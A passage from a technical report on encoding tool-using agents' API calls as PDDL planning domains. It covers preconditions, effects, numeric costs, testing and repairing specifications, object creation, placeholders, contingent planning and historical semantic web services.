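  :parameters (?o - order)
  :precondition (and (has-number ?o) (pending ?o))
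  :effect (and (on-hold ?o) (not (pending ?o))))

(:action set_hold_off
  :parameters (?o - order)
  :precondition (and (has-number ?o) (on-hold ?o))
  :effect (and (pending ?o) (not (on-hold ?o))))
```

Shrestha and colleagues do the same for the Wi-Fi, cellular, location and low-battery settings in ToolSandbox. If a setting has many values that behave alike, such as the choice among 20 delivery companies, it is shorter to write one action with the value as a parameter. The action must also take the old value as a parameter so that its effects can delete that value.

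**Conditional effects or split actions.** Suppose applying a voucher sends a subscription order for review, so the order is no longer pending, but leaves a one-off order pending. PDDL can express this in one action with the effect `(when (subscription ?o) (not (pending ?o)))`, or in two actions, one that requires `(subscription ?o)` and one that requires `(one-off ?o)`.

Conditional effects keep the file short, since three independent conditions would otherwise require eight actions, but fewer planners handle them well. According to the paper *Fast Downward*, they are the one construct in ADL, a richer action language, that doesn't translate easily into basic STRIPS even with extra inference rules. Splitting is also safer when the agent's knowledge is incomplete. If the starting state omits that an order is a subscription, the conditional version skips the deletion, and the planner may schedule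 a dispatch that the shop will refuse. If the action is split, neither version can run until the agent finds out which kind of order it has.

One action can cover several API requests, but a sensible rule is to merge requests that only read data and keep those that change data separate. If finding an order takes a login, a search and a read, and these always run together, splitting them into separate actions doesn't help the planner. But suppose one action covers both refunding an order and sending a replacement. If the refund succeeds and the replacement fails, the shop is in a state that no action in the file describes, and the agent has no reliable starting point for a new plan.

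### Numbers and costs

Suppose customers can pay from store credit, and the payment tool refuses if the balance is too low. Numeric PDDL can state this directly:

```
(:action pay_with_credit
  :parameters (?c - customer ?o - order)
  :precondition (and (has-number ?o) (placed-by ?o ?c)
                     (>= (credit ?c) (price ?o)))
  :effect (and (paid ?o) (decrease (credit ?c) (price ?o))))
```

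Many planners can't read this action. Fast Downward's *pddl support* lists all numeric planning as unsupported except for action costs, and Helmert (2020) told a user in *Problems in running fast-downward with my pddl domain / problem* that most planning systems have the same limit. Planners treat numbers separately partly because many of them fill in every variable with every possible object before they start searching. McDermott (2003) points out in *PDDL2.1 — The Art of the Possible?* that this method fails when there are infinitely many objects, so numbers can't be ordinary objects.

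The usual workaround is a yes/no fact. Before planning, ordinary code compares the balance with the price and adds `(credit-covers ana order1)` to the starting state if the credit is enough. Any classical planner can use that fact, but it goes out of date when the balance changes. If Ana has 100 euros of credit and two orders for 60 and 50 euros, the credit covers either order but not both, and the planner would still plan to pay for both.

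The developer can prevent this by making the payment action delete `credit-covers` for all of Ana's orders. The agent then pays for one order, computes the facts again and makes a new plan. However, the planner can no longer put payments for two orders of 60 and 30 euros in one plan, even though Ana could afford both. Numeric PDDL avoids this problem, but fewer planners support it, so it is worth using when several calls in one plan often draw on the same balance or quota. Otherwise the yes/no fact is simpler.

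Many classical planners support numbers only as action costs. The organizers of IPC-2008, a planning competition, defined these costs so that numbers may not appear in any condition. An action can raise a plan's total cost, but no precondition can check it, so costs can't enforce a credit limit. If looking up an order by phone costs the shop 5 cents, its action gets the effect `(increase (total-cost) 5)`. The domain file also declares `total-cost`, and the problem file asks the planner to minimize it. Fast Downward accepts only nonnegative whole numbers as costs, either written out or looked up from a fixed table (Helmert, 2022, *Error unhashable type*).

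Costs matter when several plans reach the same goal but some are more expensive or slower. Every call should cost at least 1, because even an optimal planner may add unnecessary calls if they cost 0. Whether the plan is optimal also depends on the planner's settings. Agarwal and colleagues list optimal plans among the benefits of a planner, but they run Fast Downward's LAMA configuration with a one-second limit. LAMA returns the best plan it has found by then, which may not be the cheapest.

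### How mistakes show up

Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati note in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* that a wrong specification can cause a planner to produce plans that fail or to miss plans that would work. Each row below changes one thing in the domain file and leaves the rest correct.

| Mistake | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `apply_voucher` doesn't require `has-number` | apply a voucher | the plan is `apply_voucher` alone, and the call fails because there is no order number |
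| `dispatch_order` doesn't delete `pending` | apply a voucher and dispatch | the plan may dispatch first, and then the voucher call fails |
| `find_order` adds `pending` | apply a voucher to a dispatched order | the plan finds the order and applies the voucher, and the second call fails |
| `find_order` doesn't add `has-number` | any | no plan |
| `dispatch_order` requires `paid`, which no action adds and the starting state lacks | dispatch | no plan |
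| `dispatch_order` requires `voucher-applied` | dispatch | the plan applies a voucher that nobody asked for |
| `find_order` adds `has-order-id`, but the other tools require `has-number` | any | no plan |

When a tool's documentation is unclear, there is a good reason to choose the stricter version of the action: mistakes that make the planner too strict usually appear before any call runs. Mistakes that make it too permissive appear when a real tool refuses a call, perhaps after an earlier call has changed something.

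The unwanted voucher is an exception, and probably the hardest of these mistakes to notice. An invented precondition gives "no plan" only if no tool can make it true. If some tool can, the planner adds a call to that tool, every call succeeds, and the customer gets a discount without any error being logged. A developer could easily make this mistake by writing the action from a few examples in which every order happened to have a voucher.

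A failed call doesn't show which action is wrongly specified. "Find, dispatch, apply" passes the planner's check if `dispatch_order` doesn't delete *pending* or if `apply_voucher` doesn't require it. In both cases the voucher call fails with the same error. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) therefore recommends checking the earlier actions, as well as the one that failed, for missing preconditions and effects.

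"No plan" gives even less information because it doesn't point to any action. The developer can take a sequence that works on the real tools and replay it with the validator VAL. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes two ways such a replay can fail: an action can't run in the current state, or the plan ends without reaching the goal. With the two names for the order number, the replay stops at `apply_voucher` because `(has-number order1)` is missing. The developer can then look for the action that should have added it and find that `find_order` adds `has-order-id` instead.

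### Testing the specification

The first test is whether the files parse. A parser catches missing brackets, undeclared variables and predicates with the wrong number of arguments, and gives a line number. Such errors are easy to make. In the listing printed by Agarwal and colleagues, the action for updating a customer uses four inputs but declares only one, and the problem files refer to a domain called `query-to-plan` while the domain file is named `gen-orch-planner`. Editors also help. Strobel and Kirsch (2020), in *MyPDDL*, gave a faulty domain file to people with no planning experience, and those who had syntax highlighting found 36% more errors, though with only eight participants the exact figure means little.

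The second test uses short sequences whose outcome the developer knows from the documentation or from trying them on a test account. Some must pass and others must fail. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, also specify which action in a bad sequence must be the first to fail. Without this, a sequence could fail for the wrong reason and still count as a success. For an order that starts out pending, the shop's tests might be:

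| Sequence | Expected result |
|---|---|
| find, apply, dispatch | runs, and the order has a voucher and is dispatched |
| find, dispatch | runs, and the order is dispatched without a voucher |
| apply | fails at call 1 |
| dispatch | fails at call 1 |
| find, dispatch, apply | fails at call 3 |

The second row catches the invented precondition that led to the unwanted voucher. The third and fourth catch a missing `has-number`, and the last catches the forgotten delete effect.

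The developer can also list pairs of facts that must never hold together, such as an order being both pending and dispatched. Bercher and colleagues note that existing methods can infer such pairs from a domain file. If `dispatch_order` doesn't delete *pending*, the inferred pairs won't include this one, and the developer learns of the mistake without having to think of a sequence that triggers it.

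The third test replays logged calls. For each one, a program rebuilds the state before the call and compares the tool's actual behavior with the domain file's prediction. If the tool accepted a call that the file forbids, the file contains a precondition or delete effect that the real tool doesn't have, or some earlier action lacks an add effect. If the tool refused a call that the file allows, a precondition or delete effect may be missing, though an outage or someone else's change would look the same. If the log also contains later lookups, the program can compare the order's actual status with the predicted one. Logs from a working product contain mostly successful calls, which can show that a specification is too strict but not that it is too permissive. The developer also needs the refused calls, or has to provoke some on a test account.

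When a test fails, programs can suggest repairs. Lin and colleagues look for the smallest set of added or removed preconditions and effects that makes every good sequence work and every bad one fail at the right action. The smallest repair isn't always the right one, though. Suppose `dispatch_order` doesn't delete *pending*, and the only tests are "find, apply, dispatch", which must pass, and "find, dispatch, apply", which must fail at the third call. Three different single edits satisfy both tests:

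- `dispatch_order` deletes *pending*, which is correct.
- `dispatch_order` deletes *has-number*, as if the agent forgot the order number.
- `apply_voucher` requires that the order is not dispatched.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, measured how often this kind of ambiguity matters, using 12 planning domains with randomly planted errors. The search for a smallest repair passes every test by construction, but on average it recovered only 41% of the correct edits. Language models can also use the names of actions and facts as clues, and the best of them matched the correct edits much more closely. But none passed all the tests, and the highest average pass rate was 92%.

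More tests reduce the ambiguity. The sequence "find, dispatch, dispatch" must fail at the third call. This rules out the repair that adds a condition to `apply_voucher`, because it would let the shop dispatch the same order twice. The sequence "find, dispatch, find, apply" must fail at the fourth call. This rules out the repair that deletes the order number, because the second `find_order` would restore it. The rule that no order is both pending and dispatched excludes both wrong repairs.

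## Planning when outputs are unknown until a call returns

The placeholder `order1` works in the shop's problem file because the request clearly concerns a single order. PDDL needs such invented names because the problem file lists every object before the search begins, and no action can add one later.

Web APIs don't fit this pattern. `find_order` returns a number that the agent didn't have when the planner ran. A tool that opens a return creates a record that didn't exist before. A search for a customer's orders might return no orders or forty.

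### Names for things that don't exist yet

The standard workaround is to declare spare objects. Suppose the shop adds a tool that opens a return for a dispatched order:

```
(:action open_return
  :parameters (?o - order ?r - return)
  :precondition (and (has-number ?o) (dispatched ?o) (unused ?r))
  :effect (and (return-for ?r ?o) (not (unused ?r))))
```

The problem file then declares `return1`, `return2` and so on, each with the fact `unused`. When the planner opens a return, it takes one of these names, and the delete effect removes that name's `unused` fact so that the planner cannot take it again.

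This workaround caused trouble at the 2002 planning competition. Its Settlers domain imitated computer games in which players gather resources and use them to build new production centers. The organizers supplied a stock of unallocated names, one for each new object (Long, *The Settlers Domain*, 2003). Most planners fill in all variables before they search, so they had to include every role that every name might play. Fully automated planners solved only 6 of the 20 problems, and only one planner, FF, solved more than one.

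Most of that work is pointless because the names are interchangeable. With ten spare names and two returns to open, there are 90 equivalent ways to choose the names.

The developer also has to guess how many names to declare. *Planning with Object Creation* (Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented delivery company deciding how many trucks to buy. The owner first declares 10 trucks, then worries that this is too few and declares 1,000. The planners now take months, and the best plan uses only 11. Declaring too few names can make a solvable problem look unsolvable. If the shop's file has two spare names for returns and a customer wants to send back three orders, the planner will find no plan, even though the shop could process all three.

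### What happens if actions can create objects

Corrêa and colleagues remove the guesswork by extending PDDL so that an effect can create an object. The shop's action would no longer need the parameter `?r` or the fact `unused`, and its effect would become `(:new (?r) (return-for ?r ?o))`.

When actions can create new objects, no algorithm can recognize every unsolvable planning problem. Corrêa and colleagues prove this using Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. No general method can determine whether a Turing machine will ever reach its accepting state. The proof turns any such machine into a planning problem. Each tape cell is an object, facts record the symbol in each cell and the position of the machine's head, and each action performs one step of the computation. When the head moves past the last cell, the action creates a new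 one. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts, so no planner can always determine whether a plan exists. In ordinary PDDL, the tape would have a fixed number of cells, and the search would eventually run out of states.

Breadth-first search still finds a plan whenever one exists, because there are finitely many action sequences of each length, but no algorithm can always determine that no plan exists. Hoffmann and colleagues had already proved a similar result for web services in 2009. They considered it of little practical importance because most planners look for plans and rarely try to prove that none exists. That reason applies less to an agent that should be able to tell a customer when something is impossible.

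Many heuristics ignore delete effects to make planning easier. Corrêa proves in *Delete-Free Planning with Object Creation is Undecidable* that when actions can create objects, planning remains undecidable even without delete effects.

Two kinds of limit restore a definite answer. One limits the length of the plan, since a program can try every sequence of up to, say, 20 calls. For most agents, knowing that no plan of at most 20 calls exists is probably as useful as knowing that no plan exists at all. The other limits how many objects exist at the same time. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to read many books but has a small shelf and must donate a book before buying another. The planner needs only as many names as the shelf has spaces, because it can reuse the name of a donated book.

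The gain from creating objects was modest. Corrêa and colleagues tested their extension on 75 problems, using a planner called Powerlifted that doesn't write out all actions in advance. With the better of two search methods, Powerlifted solved 46 problems when actions could create objects and 42 when the file declared them all beforehand. Fast Downward, with a comparable method and declared objects, solved 32. The order reversed under breadth-first search, where Powerlifted solved 11 problems with object creation and 19 with declared objects, and Fast Downward solved 21. On a version of Settlers without ships and harbors, the best result was 8 of 20 problems solved. Some plans took more than 100 steps where 10 would have been enough.

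### Placeholders and questions to the user

The assistant that Agarwal and colleagues built at Intuit keeps PDDL's fixed list of objects but fills it with placeholders, much like `order1`. The fact `has_value` says whether a placeholder has been filled. Here is their action for a profit and loss report, with the variables renamed for readability:

```
(:action profit_loss_api
  :parameters (?start ?end ?report - var)
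  :precondition (and (has_type ?start date) (has_type ?end date)
                     (has_type ?report profit_loss_report)
                     (has_value ?start) (has_value ?end)
                     (not (has_value ?report)))
  :effect (and (has_value ?report)
               (report_start_date ?report ?start)
               (report_end_date ?report ?end)))
```

The report is a parameter even though it is an output, because PDDL provides no other way to refer to it. The action requires an empty report and two dates with values. It fills the report and records which dates the report covers.

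If the user gives both dates, the starting state contains `has_value` for both date placeholders and the plan is a single call:

```
(profit_loss_api x_start_date x_end_date x)
```

If the user asks only for a "profit and loss report", the dates have no values and no ordinary tool in the catalog can supply them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a special action that asks for a missing value:

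```
(:action get_info_api
  :parameters (?v - var ?t - var_type)
  :precondition (and (has_type ?v ?t) (not (has_value ?v)))
  :effect (has_value ?v))
```

The planner treats a question to the user like any other call and schedules it where the plan needs it:

```
(get_info_api x_start_date date)
(get_info_api x_end_date date)
(profit_loss_api x_start_date x_end_date x)
```

This handles incomplete requests neatly, because the language model doesn't have to notice that a date is missing and has no chance to invent one at this point. The planner also can't meet the goal by asking the user for the finished report, because the goal requires the facts `report_start_date` and `report_end_date`, which only a report tool can add.

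Placeholders also record what each value belongs to. If a request involves two reports, each has its own pair of date placeholders, and the goal links each report to its own dates. A plan that uses the first report's dates for the second does not reach the goal.

`get_info_api` accepts a placeholder of any type, so in the shop the agent could ask a customer for an order number even when it has the email address and could look the number up. Both plans have the same number of calls, so plan length doesn't favor the lookup. The developer can give questions a higher cost than lookups, or limit them to types of information that a user is likely to have.

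The action is also modelled as if the user will always give a usable answer. `has_value` is true whether the date is sensible or 31 February. Intuit's system rejects a request whose end date comes before its start date, but it does this when interpreting the request, before the planner runs, so dates that the user supplies later need a separate check.

Intuit's program creates placeholders for the results a user requests and their arguments, so it can miss values needed in the middle of a chain. Suppose `find_order` required a customer ID, which the agent could look up by email. A request to dispatch an order has an order number as its argument, but no customer ID, so the problem file would contain no placeholder for the ID and the planner would find no plan. The developer would have to add spare placeholders for such intermediate values, and would again have to decide how many.

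The search grows with the number of placeholders. Two reports need four dates, so there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 ways to fill in the parameters of `profit_loss_api`, two of them useful. Ten reports need 20 dates, which makes 4,000 ways, ten of them useful. Planners can write out a few thousand actions within seconds. At Intuit, the language model took more than 99% of the processing time. An action with five or six inputs of the same type would be a bigger problem.

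### Tracking fields instead of values

Shrestha and colleagues leave individual values out of the planner's state, so they don't have to decide how many placeholders to create. Their agent, Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning (CGAP), records only which *fields* are available. A field is the name of an input or output in the tools' schemas, such as `latitude`. The fact `Available(latitude)` means that a latitude appears in the user's messages or in a successful response, regardless of which place it is for.

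CGAP's compilation rule makes a tool's required inputs its preconditions and its possible outputs its add effects, along with any facts that a developer supplies by hand. Applied to three weather tools, the rule gives:

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_city` | city | latitude, longitude |
| `resolve_date` | day | date |
| `forecast` | latitude, longitude, date | forecast |

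A user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The starting state is {city, day}. If the goal were simply *forecast*, one forecast would satisfy it, so CGAP gives each requested result its own copy of the action with one extra effect:

add(forecastᵢ) = add(forecast) ∪ {Success(i)}

The goal is then {Success(1), Success(2), Success(3)}. The shortest plan has five actions, which are one city lookup, one date resolution and three forecasts. It has only one lookup because *latitude* and *longitude* remain true after the first. But the request really takes seven calls:

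| Call | Source |
|---|---|
| look up Paris | plan |
| resolve "next Monday" | plan |
| forecast for Paris, Monday | plan |
| look up Nice | added during execution |
| forecast for Nice, Monday | plan |
| resolve "Tuesday" | added during execution |
| forecast for Nice, Tuesday | plan |

Shrestha and colleagues call the five-action version an *abstract plan*. A language model adds the two missing calls and chooses the arguments as the plan runs. Ordinary code checks that each addition leaves the rest of the plan valid.

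The abstraction suits the information in a tool catalog. A schema can specify that a lookup returns a latitude, but not which of the user's three forecasts will use a particular latitude. The fields also stay the same whether the user asks about two cities or fifty, so the problem file doesn't need to list the cities.

The plan no longer guarantees that each forecast uses the right coordinates. Once the agent has looked up Paris, all three forecasts could use the latitude of Paris, and every call would still be valid in the planner's model. The validity check also can't distinguish a redundant second lookup of Paris from the necessary lookup of Nice. The plan fixes the requested results, the kinds of information they need and the order of the calls, but the language model has to match values to cities. If it gets a city wrong, the agent makes a useless forecast call, but the same mistake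 with `dispatch_order` sends out the wrong parcel. For tools that change something, a separate placeholder for each order seems safer.

No execution that CGAP permits can complete a request with fewer successful calls than the shortest abstract plan has actions. Replacing each successful call in a completed execution with its abstract action gives a valid abstract plan. The seven weather calls, for example, become a valid plan of seven actions, two more than the shortest.

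Leaving out individual objects causes errors when a call makes a fact about one object false. Suppose the shop used a single fact `pending` for all orders and a customer wanted two of them dispatched. The first dispatch would delete `pending`, and the planner would rule out dispatching the second order, although it is still pending. This problem didn't arise in CGAP's experiments because the only delete effects concerned device settings such as Wi-Fi, and a phone has only one Wi-Fi switch. The shop's domain file avoids the problem by recording `pending` separately for each order.

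A short plan can also require a large search. CGAP uses breadth-first search, which considers every subset of the requested forecasts before it reaches the full set. For a request with ten forecasts, the planner expands about a thousand states. Eleven forecasts require slightly more than CGAP's limit of 2,048 states, so the search would stop without a plan for a long but very simple request. A planner with even a basic heuristic, such as the number of forecasts still missing, would find a plan almost directly.

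### Outputs that a tool may return

CGAP's add effects list everything that a tool *may* return, so if a response can take two forms, they include the fields of both. Suppose a customer lookup returns an email address for some customers and a phone number for others. The planner can then produce a plan in which a single lookup supplies both, although no real lookup does.

In the terms of the lemma, these add effects are permissive. CGAP's preconditions tend to be permissive too. If a tool's input schema requires one of several groups of inputs, CGAP doesn't turn those alternatives into preconditions and checks them only immediately before the call. As a result, a plan can fail when a response lacks an expected field, even though no tool has malfunctioned. CGAP's "no plan" answer still holds, because a missing field can only make a request harder to complete.

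By contrast, mismatched names such as `lat` and `latitude` hide a real connection between tools, so the planner may find no plan even when the tools could reach the goal.

How much a missing field matters depends on what the agent has already done. If a city lookup returns no coordinates, the agent can try another source. But suppose the agent cancels a customer's flight, and the search for a replacement then returns no flight number. Searching first would have been safer, but if both orders are feasible and equally long, the planner may return either. The developer can enforce the safer order by requiring, as a precondition of the cancellation, that the replacement's flight number is known.

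### Planning for several possible answers

The Intuit and CGAP planners plan for one expected outcome and leave the code that runs the plan to handle any other outcome. Other planners consider several possibilities from the start. A *conformant* planner looks for one sequence of calls that reaches the goal from every possible starting state, without using the responses. A *contingent* (or conditional) planner produces a plan that branches on what the agent observes. *SmartPM* (2018) compares such plans to trees, whereas classical plans are sequences.

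Suppose a customer wants a voucher applied and an order dispatched, but may have put the order on hold. A contingent plan finds the order, checks its status, and calls `set_hold_off` only if the order is on hold. It then applies the voucher and dispatches the order. A conformant plan doesn't check the status. It always finds the order, calls `set_hold_off`, applies the voucher, and dispatches the order. This works only if calling `set_hold_off` on an order that isn't on hold is harmless, for example because the tool returns an error and changes nothing.

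Both kinds of plan offer a stronger guarantee than a classical plan, because they cover every case in the description. But if the goal can't be reached in one of those cases, no such plan exists. For example, the shop can't add a voucher to a dispatched order. If there is any chance that the order has already gone out, a planner that requires certain success returns nothing, even if 99% of orders are still pending. A classical planner that assumes the order is pending would return a plan that almost always works.

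Unknown outputs also make the search take more computation. Ten unknown yes/no facts give 1,024 possible starting states, and a contingent plan may need a separate branch for each. Tools rarely return yes/no answers. A plan that includes a flight price lookup can't have a branch for every price, so the developer must first reduce the price to a fact such as "within budget".

### Calls that affect only new objects

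Hoffmann and colleagues looked for a class of web services that conformant planners could handle efficiently. The services they considered create new objects as outputs, and general rules such as "every train ticket is a ticket" connect the facts. A service can run in any state but does nothing if its preconditions don't hold.

The rules make planning difficult because changing one fact about an existing object can force other facts to change, and the planner must work out which ones. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that even checking a finished plan is Π₂ᵖ-complete. This means that confirming that a bad plan fails may be a hard problem even in a known failing case.

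Checking a plan is easier if every effect involves at least one newly created object and all the facts within a rule concern the same objects. Hoffmann and colleagues call this case *forward effects*. Their example is a service that takes a train x and creates a ticket y, with the effects "y is a train ticket" and "y is a ticket for x". Since y is new, the planner has no earlier information about it to revise, and what it recorded about the train stays the same. Checking a plan is then coNP-complete, as it is in ordinary conformant planning. If a program is given a case in which the plan fails, it can confirm the failure quickly, although finding such a case may still take a long time.

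Many lookups and record-creating calls have this form, but `dispatch_order` doesn't, because it changes an order that already exists. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that excluding such calls is the main weakness of the restriction. Each call could instead create a new "time step" and attach the changed facts to it, but it would also have to repeat every relevant unchanged fact.

Even with forward effects, calls can create unlimited new objects, so deciding whether a plan exists remains impossible in general. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore require effects to involve *only* new objects. A ticket service then always creates the same kind of ticket, whichever train it receives, so the problem file can describe every output in advance. It lists a spare ticket, already described as a train ticket but marked as not yet existing, and the booking action only has to mark it as existing. An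 ordinary conformant planner can solve the resulting problem.

The effect "y is a ticket for x" is no longer legal, because it mentions the old object x. The planner can establish that the customer will have a train ticket, but it can't represent which train the ticket is for. CGAP has the same limitation with its latitudes. One remedy is to define a separate predicate for each train, which Hoffmann and colleagues themselves call a "dirty hack". The basic translation also gives each service only one set of spare outputs, so a plan that needs two different tickets from the same service requires a second set.

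In return, the planner can combine services that each cover only some cases. In one example, a user wants a report on a cell protein without knowing its structure. Three services provide information about the protein's external shape, each for a different shape code, and two others cover its possible 3-D structures. The rules imply that a cell protein must have one of the first two shape codes. The planner therefore returns two calls for the external shape, two for the 3-D structure, and one to combine the results. It leaves out the third shape service because it can't be needed. For any given protein, some of the calls may do nothing, but the report is always complete.

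Hoffmann and colleagues tested the translation with the planner Conformant-FF on artificial problems in which each step had to handle several variants of an object, each with its own service. With 16 variants per step, Conformant-FF could still build six-step chains using 96 services. DLVK, a planner that accepts such rules without the restriction, handled at most 6 services on these problems within the ten-minute limit, even though it received the correct plan length in advance.

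However, when the problems also included a second chain of services unrelated to the goal, the same version of Conformant-FF solved only two problems with more than one step, both with just two variants per step. This matters for tool-using agents because most of a catalog is irrelevant to any one request. A different configuration was unaffected by the extra services, but it required each input to exist in every possible case before a service could use it, which can rule out valid plans.

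### An unknown number of results

A customer's request to "dispatch all my pending orders" is a problem for all of these encodings. Intuit's encoding needs a placeholder for each order, CGAP needs a goal for each requested result before the first call, and the translation by Hoffmann and colleagues needs a fixed supply of outputs. The right number of each is unknown until a lookup returns the customer's orders.

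*Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* describes a planner that doesn't need a list of every object. Writer's Aid, an assistant that helps authors with bibliographies, is built around an extended version that gathers information and carries out parts of the plan while still planning.

The shop can get a similar result with an ordinary classical planner by planning twice. The first plan only obtains the list of orders, which may take several calls but changes nothing. If the list contains three pending orders, the agent writes a new problem file with three order objects and a dispatch goal for each. The second plan can then use the real order numbers and keep the facts about each order separate.

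## What accurate specifications cost and when existing software models supply them

A developer who knows the shop could write its domain file in an afternoon. For a larger API, finding out what the tools really require and change takes much longer than writing the PDDL.

### Why some tools are hard to specify

Many conditions appear only in a tool's code. Suppose `apply_voucher` has an undocumented rule that refuses orders under 20 euros. A developer at the shop can read the code, but an outside developer has to infer the limit from refused calls, and a single refusal may not show whether the problem was the price, the product or the date.

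Permissions make the conditions depend on who is asking. If only managers may refund more than 100 euros, the refund action needs a precondition such as `(may-refund ?user ?order)`. As with `credit-covers`, ordinary code has to compute this fact before each request, using the user's role and the refund amount.

Servers also keep state that no response contains, such as a lock on an order that a colleague is editing. The July 2026 revision of MCP exposes some of this state. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the revision removed sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls issues a handle, such as the identifier that `create_basket` returns, and the agent passes it back as an ordinary argument. A planner can track the handle, but not whether the basket it identifies has expired.

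Other results depend on data that the planner doesn't track, such as whether a credit check approves or rejects a customer. The developer can specify "approved" as the result and replan after a rejection, or use a contingent planner.

Effects can also arrive late. A refund tool may return "accepted" within a second although the money takes three days to arrive, so the effect `(refunded ?o)` would be false until then. The accurate effect is `(refund-requested ?o)`, but then no plan can reach the goal *refunded* unless the catalog also has an action that waits for the bank.

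Even an accurate specification goes out of date. If the shop starts to require a verified email address for vouchers, the unedited domain file becomes permissive, allowing voucher calls that the shop now rejects.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the planner needs accurate IOPE specifications, which may not suit every API or may be hard to create for APIs with complex functionality. They wrote the specifications of their nine APIs by hand and treated efficient authoring as outside the scope of their work. Those nine were fairly easy cases, since most fetch a report or an answer and only two change a record, one by creating an invoice and the other by updating a customer.

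Accurate specifications also require expertise. In the MyPDDL study, Strobel and Kirsch gave eight participants a 30-minute video tutorial on planning and PDDL. All eight already knew some Lisp, a programming language whose bracketed syntax PDDL borrows. They then had six minutes to find 17 planted errors in a 54-line domain file. On average, they found 7.6 without syntax highlighting and 10.3 with it. Only two participants found all 17, both with highlighting.

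Six minutes is short, and a parser would catch many of these errors. But the developer has to know the tool to notice a forgotten delete effect.

### Web services that almost nobody described

In the 2000s, OWL-S relied on web service providers to do this work. *Contemporary Semantic Web Service Frameworks* (2012) explains that an OWL-S description links each basic process to an operation in the service's WSDL file. A provider therefore wrote the OWL-S description in addition to the WSDL file that programs already used.

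Researchers already had planners for such descriptions. *Current State and Challenges of Automatic Planning in Web Service Composition* (Rabah, Ni and colleagues, 2011) surveys two approaches. The simpler one uses only the inputs and outputs in a WSDL file so, like a specification generated from tool schemas, it has no delete effects.

The more ambitious approach translates each OWL-S process model into a system of states and transitions, then combines the systems of all the services. The planner returns a program with branches and loops, which a further step converts into an executable process language. Because a service's internal state may be hidden, the planner has to track sets of states the service could be in. A service with 10 states has 1,023 such nonempty sets, and Rabah and colleagues report that building these sets was a bottleneck. They list unpredictable outcomes and hidden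 state as open problems.

The planners had few real services to work on. One planner in the survey ran on two public test collections, one written by hand by experts and the other generated by a program.

In *Deployed Semantic Services for the Common User of the Web*, Klusch and Zhing searched the web between January 2007 and February 2008 to count the service descriptions that providers had published in OWL-S and three competing formats. Their specialized search engine combined Google, other indexes, a research paper archive and its own crawler, and it checked each description's syntax. It found 1,439 descriptions, of which only 65, or about 4%, came from outside two research test collections. A run in December found 67 such descriptions and 600 ordinary WSDL files.

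The count may have missed some descriptions, since companies may have kept theirs on internal servers and some research groups in Asia told Klusch and Zhing that access to their project repositories was restricted. The search also counted descriptions whether or not they had a working service. There is even less evidence of commercial use. A mailing-list post by adasal (2008) quotes Marin Dimitrov of the semantic technology company Ontotext, who in 2007 knew of no successful commercial product based on semantic web services.

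Klusch and Zhing point to immature technology and a lack of easy-to-use software for writing and sharing descriptions. Providers also had to choose a format, and *Semantic Description of Web Services* (2013) lists more than a dozen languages, ontologies and related projects from 2001 to 2011. But the biggest obstacle was probably that providers had to produce the descriptions, while the benefit went to whoever used the planner. A planner was of little use until many providers had described their services, so the first providers to do so had almost nothing to gain.

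A team that builds its own agent is in a better position because it chooses the tools, writes the specifications and benefits from them, without needing anyone else to take part.

### SAP's model of its own software

Developers at the German software company SAP had written preconditions and effects to manage the design of Business ByDesign, a package that customers could configure to fit their own processes. Its basic units are *business objects*, large data records such as customer quotes and purchase orders. SAP's model, called Status and Action Management (SAM), describes how each transaction changes the status of a business object.

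In *SAP Speaks PDDL*, Hoffmann, Weber and Kraft (2014) turned this model into input for a planner. SAM covers 404 kinds of business object and 2,418 transactions. Each object has up to 15 status variables and up to 12 million combinations of their values. The real model is confidential, so the paper explains it with an invented customer quote. Every action below also requires that the quote is not archived.

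| Action | Other preconditions | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| check completeness | none | complete, or not complete |
| check consistency | none | consistent, or not consistent |
| check approval status | complete, consistent, approval not yet checked | approval necessary, or not necessary |
| decide approval | approval necessary | granted, or not granted |
| submit | approval granted or not necessary | submitted |
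| mark as accepted | submitted | accepted |
| create follow-up | accepted | follow-up document exists |
| archive | none | archived |

Suppose a user wants a quote that has a follow-up document and is archived. The planner has to put archiving last, because no other action is possible after it.

Two features make the model unusually accurate. First, SAP used SAM to generate the code that checks preconditions and updates status variables, so the software blocks an action exactly when the model's precondition is false. Second, a status variable has one value at a time, so a new value automatically replaces the old one. If *pending* and *dispatched* were values of one variable in the shop, a modeler wouldn't have to specify that dispatching an order makes it no longer pending, but could still forget an effect on a different variable.

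Most of the translation was direct. The status variables, their initial values and the preconditions carried over unchanged, and the user picked the goal from drop-down menus. Actions with several possible results were difficult to translate. For example, a check returns "complete" or "not complete" depending on business object data that SAM leaves out.

A contingent plan that reaches the goal whatever the checks return usually doesn't exist. If the quote turns out to be incomplete, nothing in the model can make it complete. Repeating the check doesn't help either, because the data stay the same while the process runs. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore allow each check at most once in any run of the plan and accept some dead ends. Their plan is a tree with a branch for each result of a check, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

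- At least one result of every check leads on to the goal.
- The plan gives up after a result only if the goal really is unreachable from there.

Without the second condition, the planner could ignore a case that complicates the plan. In the example, it is allowed to stop when the quote is incomplete, but it must continue when approval turns out to be necessary, because the approval might be granted.

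Allowing each check only once also prevents a paradox. Suppose a variable starts at A, the goal is B, and the only action can result in either A or B. If the agent can repeat the action without limit, result A returns it to the starting problem. If that problem is unsolvable, the plan is allowed to give up there, so the action alone is a valid plan and the problem is solvable. If the problem is solvable, the plan is not allowed to give up there. The limit removes this contradiction because the action is no longer available after result A.

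Few existing planners accept actions with several possible outcomes, so Hoffmann and colleagues modified FF, a heuristic search planner. Its heuristic assumes that the planner can choose the outcome of every check, and it treats the values that an action replaces as still true. These simplifications only make the goal easier to reach, so a state from which the goal is still unreachable is a real dead end. In every plan the modified planner found, this test confirmed that each branch ending without reaching the goal had hit a dead end.

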